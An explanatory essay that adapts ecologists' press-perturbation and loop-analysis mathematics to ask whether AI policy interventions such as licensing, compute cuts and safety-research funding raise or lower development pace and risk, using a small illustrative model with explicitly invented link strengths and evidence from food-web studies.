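# Predicting whether interventions in AI development help or harm

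## What it means to predict the direction of an effect

To predict the direction of an effect is to say whether an intervention will make some quantity higher or lower, without saying by how much. People arguing about AI policy often make such predictions, for example that licensing will slow companies down or that more money for safety research will reduce the danger. When the parts of a system influence one another, even a prediction of direction can be wrong. In a food web, for instance, removing a predator may make its prey scarcer, because the predator also ate the prey's other enemies. Since the 1970s ecologists have developed mathematics for tracing how a lasting change in one species affects all the others, and for identifying when the effect could go in either direction. AI companies, regulators, chip suppliers, investors and researchers also affect one another in many ways, so the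 same mathematics can describe them if certain assumptions hold.

### A rule with two opposing effects

In late 2026, US senator Adam Schiff proposed a bill called the MONITOR Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would require developers of advanced AI models to get government approval before releasing them. Suppose Congress passed it.

The most obvious consequence is delay, because a company that has to test, document and wait will release later than one that does not. It also cannot spend its compliance budget on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and disputes the belief that every dollar spent on safety assessments is a dollar taken from building models.

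But the same rule could also speed the company up. Customers who trust a licensed product may buy more of it, and higher sales attract investors. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the European Commission's AI Office, argues that regulation creates trust, which then stimulates innovation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes her with approval. Some evidence supports the link between regulation and trust. In a survey reported by the technology news site DIGIT, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/23, though people who feel more comfortable may not buy more. There is more direct evidence about behaviour from British policing, where many forces held back from newer biometric tools because no legal framework covered them, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*.

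The second half of the chain is less certain. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide when to keep checking on a developer and when to stop, and finds that cheap monitoring and credible sanctions help sustain high adoption of safe AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as an open question when users' trust and adoption slow a risky race between companies and when they accelerate it.

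The rule slows companies down by causing delay, but it also speeds them up because the extra trust brings in investment. Knowing the direction of each effect isn't enough to predict the direction of the net effect, which also depends on their sizes. One would need to know how much delay the rule causes, how much investment the extra trust brings in, how much each unit of investment speeds companies up, and how long the extra money lasts.

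### Presses, pulses and signed graphs

In 1984 the ecologists Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin distinguished two ways of disturbing a community of species. In a pulse perturbation, the experimenter delivers a single shock and then leaves the system alone. In a press perturbation, the experimenter changes one part of the system and maintains the change. *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* (Justus 2006) gives the example of a lake in which the supply of a nutrient moves from one constant rate to another and the fish populations adjust. A licensing law for AI is a press because it stays in force, while a six-month pause that then lapses is closer to a pulse. After a pulse, every variable in a stable system returns to its earlier level. A press changes the levels at which the variables settle, and predicting the direction of its effect means predicting which way each of those levels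 moves.

Ecologists draw a signed graph to trace a press through a system. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another stands for a direct effect, marked plus if more of the first variable makes the second grow and minus if it makes the second shrink. An indirect effect runs through at least one other variable, so two variables with no arrow between them can still affect each other strongly.

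Putting a number on every arrow turns the graph into a table called the community matrix, usually written A. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) defines the number in row *i* and column *j* as the direct effect of species *j* on the growth rate of species *i*, measured at a steady state, a point where nothing is changing. Ecologists have used the same name for several different matrices, each suited to a different kind of press, and *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (Novak) distinguishes them. From here on, "community matrix" means the one Giordano and Altafini define.

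A three-variable sketch of the licensing example is enough to show how the method works. The variables are the strictness of regulation, investment in AI companies, and pace, which is how fast those companies improve their models' capabilities. The letters stand for positive numbers with no values assigned yet.

| Direct effect on the growth of: | from regulation | from investment | from pace |
|---|---|---|---|
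| Regulation | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Investment | +t | −c | 0 |
| Pace | −d | +b | −a |

Here *d* is the delay regulation causes, *t* is the investment it attracts by building trust, and *b* is the speedup that investment gives the companies. The diagonal entries are negative because each variable tends to fall back without support: enforcement weakens, extra investment declines at rate *c*, and a burst of progress fades at rate *a* as it uses up the easy gains.

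### From direct effects to the net effect

The net effect of a press on a variable is the final change in that variable after the press has acted through every direct and indirect route. Deriving it takes three steps.

Start by measuring each variable as a departure from its steady state, so that every one of them begins at zero, and collect these departures in a list called x. Close to the steady state, the rates of change are roughly proportional to the departures, so the list of rates is Ax. Now add the press, a constant push u on one or more variables:

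rate of change = Ax + u

At the new steady state nothing changes any longer, so the left side is zero and Ax = −u. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of A gives the result:

x = −A⁻¹u

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the table −A⁻¹ is a net effect, the final change in variable *i* per unit of sustained push on variable *j*. *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (Koslicki and Novak, 2017) starts from the more general case in which the rates are curved functions of the species' abundances, f(N) + u, and derives the same −A⁻¹ as a first-order approximation.

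For the licensing sketch one can do the algebra by hand. With a push u on regulation, the three rates at the new steady state are:

0 = −regulation + u

0 = t × regulation − c × investment

0 = −d × regulation + b × investment − a × pace

The first line gives regulation = u. The second then gives investment = tu/c. Putting both into the third yields:

pace = (bt/c − d) × u/a

So licensing slows the companies if *d* is larger than *bt/c*, and speeds them up if it is smaller. For example, if *a*, *c* and *d* are 1 and *b* is 0.5, each unit of regulation lowers pace by 0.5 when *t* is 1 and raises it by 0.5 when *t* is 3. The signed graph is the same in both cases. In the second case, the delay takes effect before the investment has built up, so pace falls at first and only later rises above its old level. Early results would therefore mislead anyone who used them to judge the law.

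The outcome gets harder to guess as the number of links grows. Koslicki and Novak work through a food web of four species, in which species 2 eats species 1, species 3 eats species 2, and species 4 eats both 2 and 3. They change one number, reducing the benefit that species 4 gets from species 2 from 0.045 to 0.005. No arrow changes sign and the system stays stable, but two of the sixteen net effects reverse. One is the effect of species 1 on itself. Steadily adding individuals of species 1 eventually makes the species scarcer when the benefit is 0.045, but more abundant when it is 0.005.

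The formula requires a stable steady state, meaning one to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The press must also lead to a new stable steady state, which is far from obvious for AI development. Finally, the change has to be small. Justus argues that, strictly speaking, the neighbourhood in which the linear equations hold has no finite size, so any real frost or chemical spill carries a community out of it. A national licensing regime is not a small change either. The direction found for a small press may well be the same for a large one, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

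The remaining assumption is that the links stay fixed while the variables change. If licensing drives smaller companies to merge or investors to move to another country, the numbers in A change too, and a net effect computed from the old numbers describes the system as it was before the law.

### Loop analysis

A community matrix for *n* species has *n*² possible entries, so filling one in is hard work. Dambacher (2003) notes that the method of Bender, Case and Gilpin needs *n* separate press experiments, each with *n* measured responses. Dambacher could find only two published uses of it in nature, on an old-field food web and a university lawn.

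The American ecologist Richard Levins had already proposed a way around this in 1974. At the time, large projects were trying to simulate whole ecosystems in numerical detail, and Levins doubted that anyone could measure all the parameters or understand the result. The signs of the interactions are much easier to determine. A naturalist who sees that foxes eat hares knows which arrow is plus and which is minus without measuring anything. Levins's method, loop analysis, derives the net effects from those signs and the feedback loops the arrows form.

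An analyst lists every path of arrows from the pressed variable to the variable of interest and multiplies the links along each path. The analyst then weights each path by the feedback among the variables it leaves out, adds up the results, and divides by the feedback of the whole system. Feedback is the effect of a change in a variable on that same variable through a loop, which either enlarges the change (positive) or counteracts it (negative).

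In the licensing sketch, two paths lead from regulation to pace. The path through investment contributes *bt*. The direct path has strength −*d*, but because it bypasses investment, it is multiplied by investment's self-damping, *c*, and contributes −*dc*. The net effect is (*bt* − *dc*)/*ac*, which is the earlier answer in another form. The faster new investment fades, the larger *c* is and the more weight the direct path gets. This weight is easy to overlook when reasoning from a diagram.

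In a stable system, the sign of the whole system's feedback is already known, so dividing by it at the end can change the size of a net effect but cannot reverse it. Suppose that fast progress alarms legislators, so that pace raises regulation with strength *k*. If *m* stands for *bt/c* − *d*, the effect on pace becomes *mu*/(*a* − *km*), and stability requires *a* to be larger than *km*. The new loop reduces the effect if *m* is negative and amplifies it if *m* is positive. Because the denominator is positive, licensing still slows the companies in exactly the same cases as before.

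Often the signs alone do not determine the net effect, and loop analysis gives an ambiguous answer, such as "positive if *bt* exceeds *dc*". Such effects are called sign-indeterminate. Justus sees merit in the method even then, because it shows which comparison matters and therefore what researchers need to measure. But the number of comparisons grows quickly as variables and links are added.

Economists knew both the technique and its weakness well before ecologists did. Cosme, Thomas and Gaucherel (2023), in *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling*, trace loop analysis to the economics of the 1920s. Paul Samuelson warned in 1947 that economists could predict little beyond the simple cases from signs alone, and in 1962 Kelvin Lancaster found a first set of conditions under which signs are enough. In 1965 James Quirk and Richard Ruppert found related conditions for stability instead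 of direction, which indicate how demanding such conditions are. Justus (2005), in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis*, points out that an ecological community would satisfy Quirk and Ruppert's conditions only if it contained no competitors and no symbionts, which is extremely implausible.

### Direction of what?

Suppose someone measured every link and established that licensing lowers pace. The direction of overall risk would still be unknown, because risk also depends on other variables. Licensing might also shrink safety research, for instance if investors withdraw and companies cut their safety teams first. Judging the effect on risk then requires weighing the fall in pace against the fall in safety research. A community matrix doesn't contain those weights, so two people could agree on every number in A and still disagree about whether the law made the world safer.

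An intervention can improve one outcome and worsen another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an economic model of the AI market and finds that requiring a minimum level of safety raises companies' investment in safety. A strict requirement also cuts their profits, which might slow adoption or drive the company that supplies the underlying AI model out of the market. The economic model covers only lower-impact failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, so its finding that safety investment rises does not show that the risk of catastrophe falls.

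Whether a change is good all things considered depends on values as well as effects. If a legal framework leads more police forces to use biometric AI, people will disagree about whether to welcome the increase. Jay Obernolte, the congressman who introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and also keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Someone with those aims would see faster American progress under the law as a success, while someone who thinks that pace is the main source of danger would see it as a backfire. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed completely about what effects the law has and how large they are.

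### Three views of how much one can predict

The most pessimistic view is that the direction of a net effect is usually unpredictable. It draws on the study of food webs, where the ecologist Peter Yodzis found in 1988 that plausible uncertainty about how strongly species interact left the direction of many effects undetermined. In AI, the corresponding worry is that much safety work could as easily harm as help.

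On a more hopeful view, the structure of the graph and rough knowledge of a few strong links are often enough to predict the direction of an effect. Giordano and Altafini show that in monotone systems, where no two paths between the same variables work in opposite directions, every net effect has a fixed sign however strong the links are. The licensing sketch is not monotone because its two routes work in opposite directions, so predicting the direction of its net effect would require knowing that one route is much stronger than the other.

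The remaining view is that predictions should start with incentives rather than arrows, because companies and governments choose how to respond, and their incentives determine the arrows. Tsoy's model gives this view some support. Weak safety rules lowered investment in safety in an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, but they do not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model treated costs, competition and bargaining.

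Which of these views we should believe depends partly on whether models built from signs alone agree with fuller models and with observations. It also depends on whether AI development ever settles into anything like a steady state, and on what happened after past interventions in AI.

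## A small model of labs, regulation, compute and safety research

The licensing sketch contained only one intervention. Comparing several requires a larger model, and four variables are enough: the pace of the labs, the supply of compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), regulation, and safety research. Recent events give some support to each link between these variables, but nobody has measured how strong the links are, so the strengths used below are invented. The results illustrate how such a system can behave and are not forecasts about any real policy.

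### Four variables and six links

L stands for pace, C for the supply of compute, R for the strictness of the rules in force, and S for safety researchers and their work. Some of these letters had different meanings in the licensing sketch.

| Direct effect on the growth of: | from L | from C | from R | from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace L | −1 | +a | −d | +e |
| Compute C | +b | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulation R | +c | 0 | −1 | 0 |
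| Safety research S | 0 | 0 | +f | −1 |

The −1 entries are the same self-damping as in the licensing sketch, now equally fast for all four variables. We can read each variable as a percentage above or below its usual level, so a = 0.8 means that 1% more compute eventually raises pace by 0.8% if nothing else responds.

The link from compute to pace has the best evidence. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because within each family the algorithms stay the same while the training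 compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a weaker link, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In percentage terms, *a* is about 0.5, compared with 1 in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where the relationship is proportional. C also measures different things in the two models. The pace depends on the amount of research compute in *Prizes*, but on the growth of compute in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where a one-off loss of chips would delay progress without changing its later rate.

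Pace in turn affects compute through the money available to buy it. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion after its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and it named expanding compute as one purpose of the funding. Its stock market listing in November raised about $91.6 billion more, according to Anthropic (2026), and a group of suppliers including Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and AMD bought a further $26 billion of shares.

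Compute probably responds faster when progress speeds up than when it slows down. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of that spending or must pay it regardless of how much it uses. Much of the compute would therefore arrive even if progress slowed. In the small model, compute responds equally fast in both directions.

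Fast progress also alarms legislators, which links pace to regulation. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI. These events support the sign of *c* but reveal little about its size, because bills are not laws.

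Regulation in turn slows the labs. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that American developers already need approval before release. But a lab can keep training a model and using it internally while it waits for permission to release it. Regulation may therefore delay research, which is what L measures, much less than it delays release.

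Regulation also creates safety work. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditing is not quite research, and a rush to hire auditors could draw people away from research, so *f* might be smaller than this example implies.

The link from safety research to pace is the most doubtful of the six. Safety research can increase the pace by making models more usable, as training on human feedback did for chatbots, and safety researchers sometimes move to capability work. But safety research also competes for compute. *Prizes* divides a fixed total of compute among customer services, capability research and safety research, so compute used for safety has to come from one of the other two. The small model leaves out this competition because S counts only people and their work. If the competition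 were strong enough, *e* would be negative.

### Solving for the net effects

Suppose a donor permanently increases funding for safety research, by enough to raise S by one unit if nothing else responded. At the new steady state all four rates of change are zero, so:

C = bL

R = cL

S = fR + 1 = cfL + 1

L = aC − dR + eS

Substituting the first three lines into the fourth leaves an equation in L alone:

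L = abL − cdL + cefL + e

Moving every L to the left-hand side gives L × (1 − ab + cd − cef) = e. The bracket turns up in every result, so it is worth naming:

D = 1 − ab + cd − cef

Pace therefore changes by e/D. Substituting this into the third line gives a change in S of 1 + cef/D, which simplifies to (1 − ab + cd)/D.

The 1 in D represents the self-limitation of pace, and the other terms are the model's three feedback loops. Faster progress attracts compute, which speeds progress up further (*ab*). It also leads to regulation, which slows progress down (*cd*). The same regulation requires safety work, which speeds progress up (*cef*). The two amplifying loops shrink D and so enlarge every net effect, while the counteracting loop does the opposite. D is positive whenever the system is stable. In this model, a positive D also guarantees stability as long as *e* is not negative.

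The same algebra with a push of +1 on regulation, or −1 on compute, completes the set.

| Sustained push | Change in pace L | Change in safety research S |
|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | e/D | (1 − ab + cd)/D |
| Tighten regulation | (ef − d)/D | f(1 − ab)/D |
| Cut compute | −a/D | −acf/D |

Since D is positive, each effect has the same sign as its numerator. Funding safety research raises pace whenever *e* is positive, because the only route from S to L is the direct one. Cutting compute always lowers pace. It also lowers safety research, because slower progress causes less alarm, so regulation relaxes and companies do less of the safety work it required.

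As in the licensing sketch, stricter regulation has two opposing effects on pace, but the second now works through safety research instead of investment. Regulation slows labs directly with strength *d*. It also increases safety research, which speeds labs up, for an indirect effect of strength *ef*. If *ef* is larger than *d*, stricter regulation makes progress faster.

### Three interventions with invented numbers

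This example uses a = 0.8, b = 0.5, c = 0.5, d = 0.4 and f = 0.6, with two values of e, the doubtful link. D is 0.65 when e = 0.5 and 0.53 when e = 0.9, so the system is stable in both cases. The risk index is L − S, which gives pace and safety research equal weight, and a rise in it counts as harm.

| Sustained push | *e* | Pace L | Safety research S | Risk index L − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | 0.5 | +0.77 | +1.23 | −0.46 |
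| Tighten regulation | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.55 | −0.71 |
| Cut compute | 0.5 | −1.23 | −0.37 | −0.86 |
| Fund safety research | 0.9 | +1.70 | +1.51 | +0.19 |
| Tighten regulation | 0.9 | +0.26 | +0.68 | −0.42 |
| Cut compute | 0.9 | −1.51 | −0.45 | −1.06 |

(The index comes from unrounded values, so the last digit can differ by one from a subtraction of the figures shown.)

When *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, funding safety research goes from helping to harming. The funding still increases safety research, and by more than it did at 0.5, but it now speeds up the labs by a larger amount. Whether the other two interventions help or harm does not change. So uncertainty about one link can make it unclear whether one intervention helps or harms without making the others unpredictable.

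Tightening regulation lowers pace by 0.15 when *e* is 0.5 but raises it by 0.26 when *e* is 0.9, so someone who supports regulation in order to slow AI down would be wrong in the second case. The risk index falls in both cases because the rules add more to safety research than to pace.

The formulas also give the value of *e* at which each effect reverses. With the other strengths fixed, stricter rules begin to raise pace when *e* passes *d/f*, which is about 0.67. Funding safety research begins to raise the risk index at 0.8, and regulation does so at about 1.27. Cutting compute never raises the index as long as the system stays stable. Knowing only that *e* lies between 0 and 0.6 would therefore be enough to tell whether each of the three interventions raises or lowers the index. An estimate of 0.5 to 0.9 would be enough for regulation and compute, but not for safety funding.

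Funding safety research raises the index when *e* exceeds 1 − ab + cd, so the threshold for *e* depends on the other links. A stronger link from compute to pace makes a backfire more likely, because any acceleration that safety work causes attracts compute, which accelerates progress again. When *e* is 0.9, the two published treatments of compute lead to opposite conclusions about funding safety research, even though the funding buys no chips. The index falls by 0.07 if *a* is 0.5, as *Prizes* would suggest, and rises by 0.47 if *a* is 1, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

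The competition for compute described in *Prizes* could shift the result in the opposite direction. Suppose safety research takes so much compute from capability research that *e* drops to −0.3, with *a* back at 0.8. Funding safety research then slows the labs, and the index falls by 1.24, far more than in either case in the table.

Only the signs of the effects in the table can safely be compared across interventions. A unit of safety funding, a unit of regulation and a unit of compute have different costs and face different political obstacles, so the larger effect of cutting compute (−0.86, against −0.71 for regulation) does not make it the better policy. Effects on the same variable can be added, because the model is linear. With *e* at 0.9, one unit of safety funding combined with one unit of stricter regulation lowers the index by 0.23, so an intervention that backfires alone can be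 part of a package that helps.

The harm from safety funding also takes a long time to appear. With *e* at 0.9, the risk index first falls, because the new researchers start work before their results have sped up anyone else. It reaches about −0.40 after roughly one unit of time, then climbs, passes its starting level after about six units, and settles at +0.19. A unit is the time a variable left alone takes to close about 63% of the gap to its normal value. If a unit were a year, someone evaluating the funding after three years would conclude that it had reduced risk.

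### How much weight safety research gets

All these verdicts assume that a 1% rise in safety research cancels out a 1% rise in pace. There is no particular reason to think so. If each unit of safety research counts *w* times as much as a unit of pace, the risk index becomes L − wS, and cutting compute changes it by:

(−a + w × acf)/D = a × (wcf − 1)/D

This is positive when *w* exceeds 1/(cf), which is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, with the numbers above. So cutting compute does harm in this model if safety research gets more than about 3.3 times the weight of pace. At a weight of 4, the cut raises the index by 0.25 when *e* is 0.5. The cut slows the labs, but the slower pace also reduces alarm, which leads to less regulation and therefore less safety research.

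Neither *a* nor *e* affects this threshold. The strength of the link from compute to pace determines how large the harm or benefit is, but whether it is a harm or a benefit depends only on how strongly progress provokes regulation, how much safety work that regulation creates, and how valuable that work is.

The other two interventions do harm at low weights. With *e* at 0.9, funding safety research does harm when *w* is below about 1.13, and tightening regulation does harm when *w* is below about 0.39. All three interventions help when *w* is between 1.13 and 3.3. If one person set *w* to 1 and another set it to 4, they would disagree about both safety funding and compute cuts, even if they agreed on every link.

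Adding a link that the model omits could also change the threshold. Anthropic listed safety and interpretability research among the purposes of its $65 billion funding round, so commercial success may pay for safety work directly as well as leading to rules that require it. Adding a link of strength 0.2 from pace to safety research lowers the threshold from about 3.3 to 2. Cutting compute would then be harmful by more people's standards, because slower labs would have less money for safety and face less regulation.

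### A push for stricter rules that leaves fewer of them

In the table of formulas, a lasting push to tighten regulation changes the level of regulation by (1 − ab)/D and changes S by f(1 − ab)/D. The push leaves stricter rules in force if *ab* is less than 1 but, surprisingly, looser rules if *ab* is greater than 1.

If a = 1.5, b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, then D is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the system is stable. A push of +1 on regulation changes pace by −1/0.5 = −2 and regulation by (1 − 1.5)/0.5 = −1. Once the system settles, there is less regulation than before the push. This is because c is 1, so the 2-unit fall in pace lowers regulation by 2, while the push raises it by only 1.

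With these numbers, labs and compute would keep driving each other up if regulation never responded, because each extra unit of pace attracts enough compute to produce another 1.5 units. Only regulation holds them back. A push for stricter rules slows the labs a little, which shrinks compute and slows the labs further. Most of the public concern that sustained the existing rules then disappears, so regulation ends up weaker even though campaigners are still pushing as hard as before. In Koslicki and Novak's food web, steadily adding individuals of one species similarly made that species scarcer in the end.

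Regulation becomes stricter at first, peaking at about 0.58 above its old level. It returns to that level after about four units of time and then keeps falling. Someone who judged the campaign by the rules in force would see early success followed by total failure, even though the campaign causes a large and lasting slowdown in pace. The campaign helps on the equally weighted risk index, provided *f* is below 2. But safety research falls along with regulation, so with *f* at 0.6, anyone who weighted safety research more than 3.3 times as heavily as pace would call the outcome harmful.

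This example is more extreme than the earlier ones. It requires *ab* to exceed 1, so if *a* is only 0.5, *b* must exceed 2, meaning a 1% rise in pace would have to bring in more than 2% extra compute. Regulation must also respond strongly enough to keep the system stable. The example shows that the reversal can happen in a stable system with only three variables and no unusual links, but it is not evidence that AI regulation behaves this way today.

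### A published map of 22 parameters

Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Interaction Network Model* is much broader than a four-variable model, with 22 parameters of AI safety sorted into four clusters: epistemic, governance, technical safety, and exposure to threats. It describes seven feedback loops among them, assigns net influence scores, and recommends intervening on the parameters with the highest scores. Epistemic health, roughly how well a society can tell what is true, ranks first at +5, followed by the quality of institutions at +3.

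A parameter's net influence score on the map is the total strength of its outgoing direct links minus the total strength of its incoming ones. For epistemic health, that is 8 − 3 = +5. The score measures whether a parameter affects others more than they affect it, not whether raising the parameter makes anything better.

The scores ignore whether a link is positive or negative. The intensity of racing between labs gets +1, the same as public trust, although the map treats racing as a danger and trust as a benefit. The map's definition of a reinforcing link also conflicts with its example. It defines a reinforcing link as one where an increase in the first parameter increases the second, but the example is racing that lowers safety culture.

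The scores also don't account for feedback. They count only direct links, so an effect that passes through a third parameter or loops back to its origin adds nothing. The seven loops are listed separately. One of them, in which racing leads to accidents, accidents to regulation, and regulation to less racing, closely resembles the loop *cd* in the small model. Feedback does influence a later ranking of places to intervene, where racing comes third, ahead of human expertise, even though expertise has the higher score (+2). But that ranking is based on judgement about a parameter's position in the loops, with no calculation to support it.

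Nobody else can do the calculation from the published figures either. The map scores only nine of its 22 parameters and lists only 14 links. Epistemic health has an outgoing score of 8 but only one listed outgoing link, to public trust. Racing has two strong outgoing links and a score of 6, which suggests that a strong link counts as 3. If so, more than half of epistemic health's score comes from unlisted links.

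Those 14 links also contain no closed loop, so none of the seven loops can be assembled from them. No more than one route joins any two parameters. The links therefore include no backfire path, and every net effect derived from them would have a definite direction, but only because of what the list leaves out. A map drawn this way would never show safety funding raising risk, however strong the link from safety research to pace really is.

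Longterm Wiki acknowledges some of these problems. It describes its link strengths as order-of-magnitude guesses, says that many of the relationships are theoretical, and warns that the structure may change as AI advances. It also estimates how long each link takes to act, from immediate to several years, which is more realistic than the small model's single speed for every link. It is a useful inventory of what might affect what. But even with better estimates of the strengths, its scores would not predict whether an intervention helps or harms, because the scoring method discards the signs and the loops.

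In the small model, the method gives regulation a score of +0.5, compute +0.3, safety research −0.1 and pace −0.7 when *e* is 0.5. When *e* is 0.9, the score of safety research rises to +0.3, level with compute, because its outgoing link is stronger. By this measure, safety research is now a more attractive place to intervene, even though funding it raises the risk index at that value of *e*.

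## The view that direction is usually unpredictable: evidence from food webs

In the small model, uncertainty about one link was enough to make it unclear whether funding safety research helps or harms. Ecologists who study food webs face dozens of uncertain links at once. Many have concluded that a diagram of who eats whom is a poor guide to which species will gain or lose from a press, and that rough measurements of the links often don't settle the question either.

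### Simulated and real experiments

In the 1988 paper that is the usual starting point, Peter Yodzis took diagrams of real food webs, including one of Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island, and assigned plausible random strengths to the links. Each set of strengths gives its own net effects. If a net effect has the same sign across these sets, its direction is determined. In *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, Iles and Novak (2016) follow Yodzis in using this consistency to measure how predictable a web is.

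Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, describe the direction of the long-term outcomes as highly indeterminate and say it was also unclear which species would change the most. Yodzis warned ecologists not to take for granted even their most basic expectation, that adding predators will leave fewer prey.

This setup made prediction easier by assuming that the diagram was correct and the community was close to a steady state, which left only the interaction strengths uncertain. Someone drawing a diagram of AI development can't be sure that the diagram is correct, that the system is close to a steady state, or how strong the interactions are.

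*Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs* (Montoya, Woodward and colleagues, 2009) addresses the objection that random interaction strengths exaggerate the problem, because a real lake has only one set of strengths. It analyses nine webs with unusually good data. For one of them, a stream in south-east England, researchers dissected the guts of more than 4,000 predators to see what they had eaten. For another, a Scottish estuary, they estimated the strengths largely from the body sizes of predators and prey. In 40% of predator–prey links across the nine webs, the predator's net effect on its prey was positive, so a prediction based on the negative direct effect would have had the wrong sign.

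That figure shows how often net effects are surprising, not how often they are unpredictable. Once the interaction strengths are known, the matrix determines each net effect, including the surprising ones. Montoya and colleagues think prediction is possible if ecologists estimate the key strengths correctly. Their net effects were also only calculated, and nobody checked them by adding predators to the nine communities.

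In an experiment, Attayde and Hansson hung eight plastic enclosures in the water, each holding about three cubic metres, and put three perch in each of four of them. After 14 and 28 days they measured how fast the algae and tiny animals had grown with and without fish. They compared every fish enclosure with every control, which gave 16 estimates of each effect, and used these estimates to simulate 10,000 outcomes. They counted a direction as settled if at least 90% of the outcomes agreed.

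Most effects failed that test. The effects on the two algae with the largest median responses after 14 days, one positive and one negative, also failed, so a large median effect can still have an uncertain direction. Some of the effects that passed were surprising, such as the plankton-eating fish increasing the growth rate of animal plankton as a whole after 28 days.

But the experiment is weak evidence of where the plankton populations would finally have settled. Each treatment had only four enclosures, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The experiment was also too short by Yodzis's rule of thumb that a press should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey. Here, that would have meant several months. Directions were easier to establish after 28 days than after 14, and easier for broad groups of plankton than for single genera.

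### Why more variables make it harder

Adding a variable to a diagram adds a few links but can add a great many routes. Suppose every variable directly affects every other. The number of routes from one variable to another, without passing through any variable twice, then grows as follows:

| Variables | Direct links | Routes between any two variables |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 30 | 65 |
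| 8 | 56 | 1,957 |
| 10 | 90 | 109,601 |

No real food web is this densely connected, but the pattern is similar in sparser ones. Iles and Novak cite earlier work showing that the number of possible indirect pathways grows geometrically with the size of the network.

The extra routes can matter because long routes are not always weak. An effect passing through a variable is roughly multiplied by the strength of the link leading into it and divided by that variable's self-damping. In the small AI model, self-damping is 1 and every link is weaker than that, so each extra step shrinks the effect. In the food web that Koslicki and Novak analyse, the three consumer species have a self-damping of only 0.015, while most of the links into them have a strength of 0.1 or 1. An extra step can then enlarge an effect, and a long route can outweigh a short one. We don't know whether AI development is more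 like the small model or the food web, because nobody has measured how quickly a burst of investment or regulation fades by itself.

### Counting the terms on each side

When a diagram has too many routes to compare one by one, it is still possible to count them. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2002), in *Relevance of community structure in assessing indeterminacy of ecological predictions*, proposed a score for this purpose. The score treats all the terms that loop analysis adds together as equally strong, and divides the net number by the total:

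weight = |positive terms − negative terms| / (positive terms + negative terms)

The weight is 1 when every term has the same sign, which makes the direction certain, and 0 when equally many terms are positive and negative. The weighted-predictions matrix lists these weights for every pair of variables.

*Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems* (Dambacher, Li and Rossignol, 2003) illustrates the weight with a plankton community of five variables. The fourth variable's effect on the second has two positive terms and one negative term, so its weight is 1/3. The first variable's effect on itself has six terms of one sign and one of the other, so its weight is 5/7, or 0.71. Of the community's 25 net effects, eight have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 0.

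To find out how much weight makes the majority sign reliable, they drew random strengths for 18 model communities of five or ten variables. The majority sign was generally right more than 90% of the time when the weight was above 0.5, but its reliability fell quickly below that.

Yodzis's food web of Narragansett Bay scores poorly by this standard. Its weights are all below 0.31 and average 0.10, which corresponds to 55 terms on one side and 45 on the other. In a food web from an abandoned field, only four of 36 weights were above zero, and all four were 0.10.

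We should expect low weights in a large, mixed network. If a coin toss decided the sign of each term, the average weight would be about 0.25 with ten terms, 0.08 with a hundred and 0.008 with ten thousand. Real signs are not random in this way, but the more terms there are, the more strongly they must be skewed toward positive or negative to keep the weight high.

In the small AI model, the effect of regulation on pace, (*ef* − *d*)/D, has one positive term and one negative term, so its weight is 0/2 = 0. The full set of weights, with all six links positive in size, is:

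| Sustained push on | Effect on pace L | on compute C | on regulation R | on safety research S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute C | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Regulation R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety research S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

All four effects of regulation, including its effect on itself, have a weight of zero, while ten of the other twelve effects are certain. The remaining two are also certain in a stable system, but the weights don't show this because they are calculated without using stability. For example, funding safety research changes safety research by (1 − *ab* + *cd*)/D. The numerator equals D + *cef*, which must be positive in a stable system. The same reasoning shows that adding compute always results in more compute.

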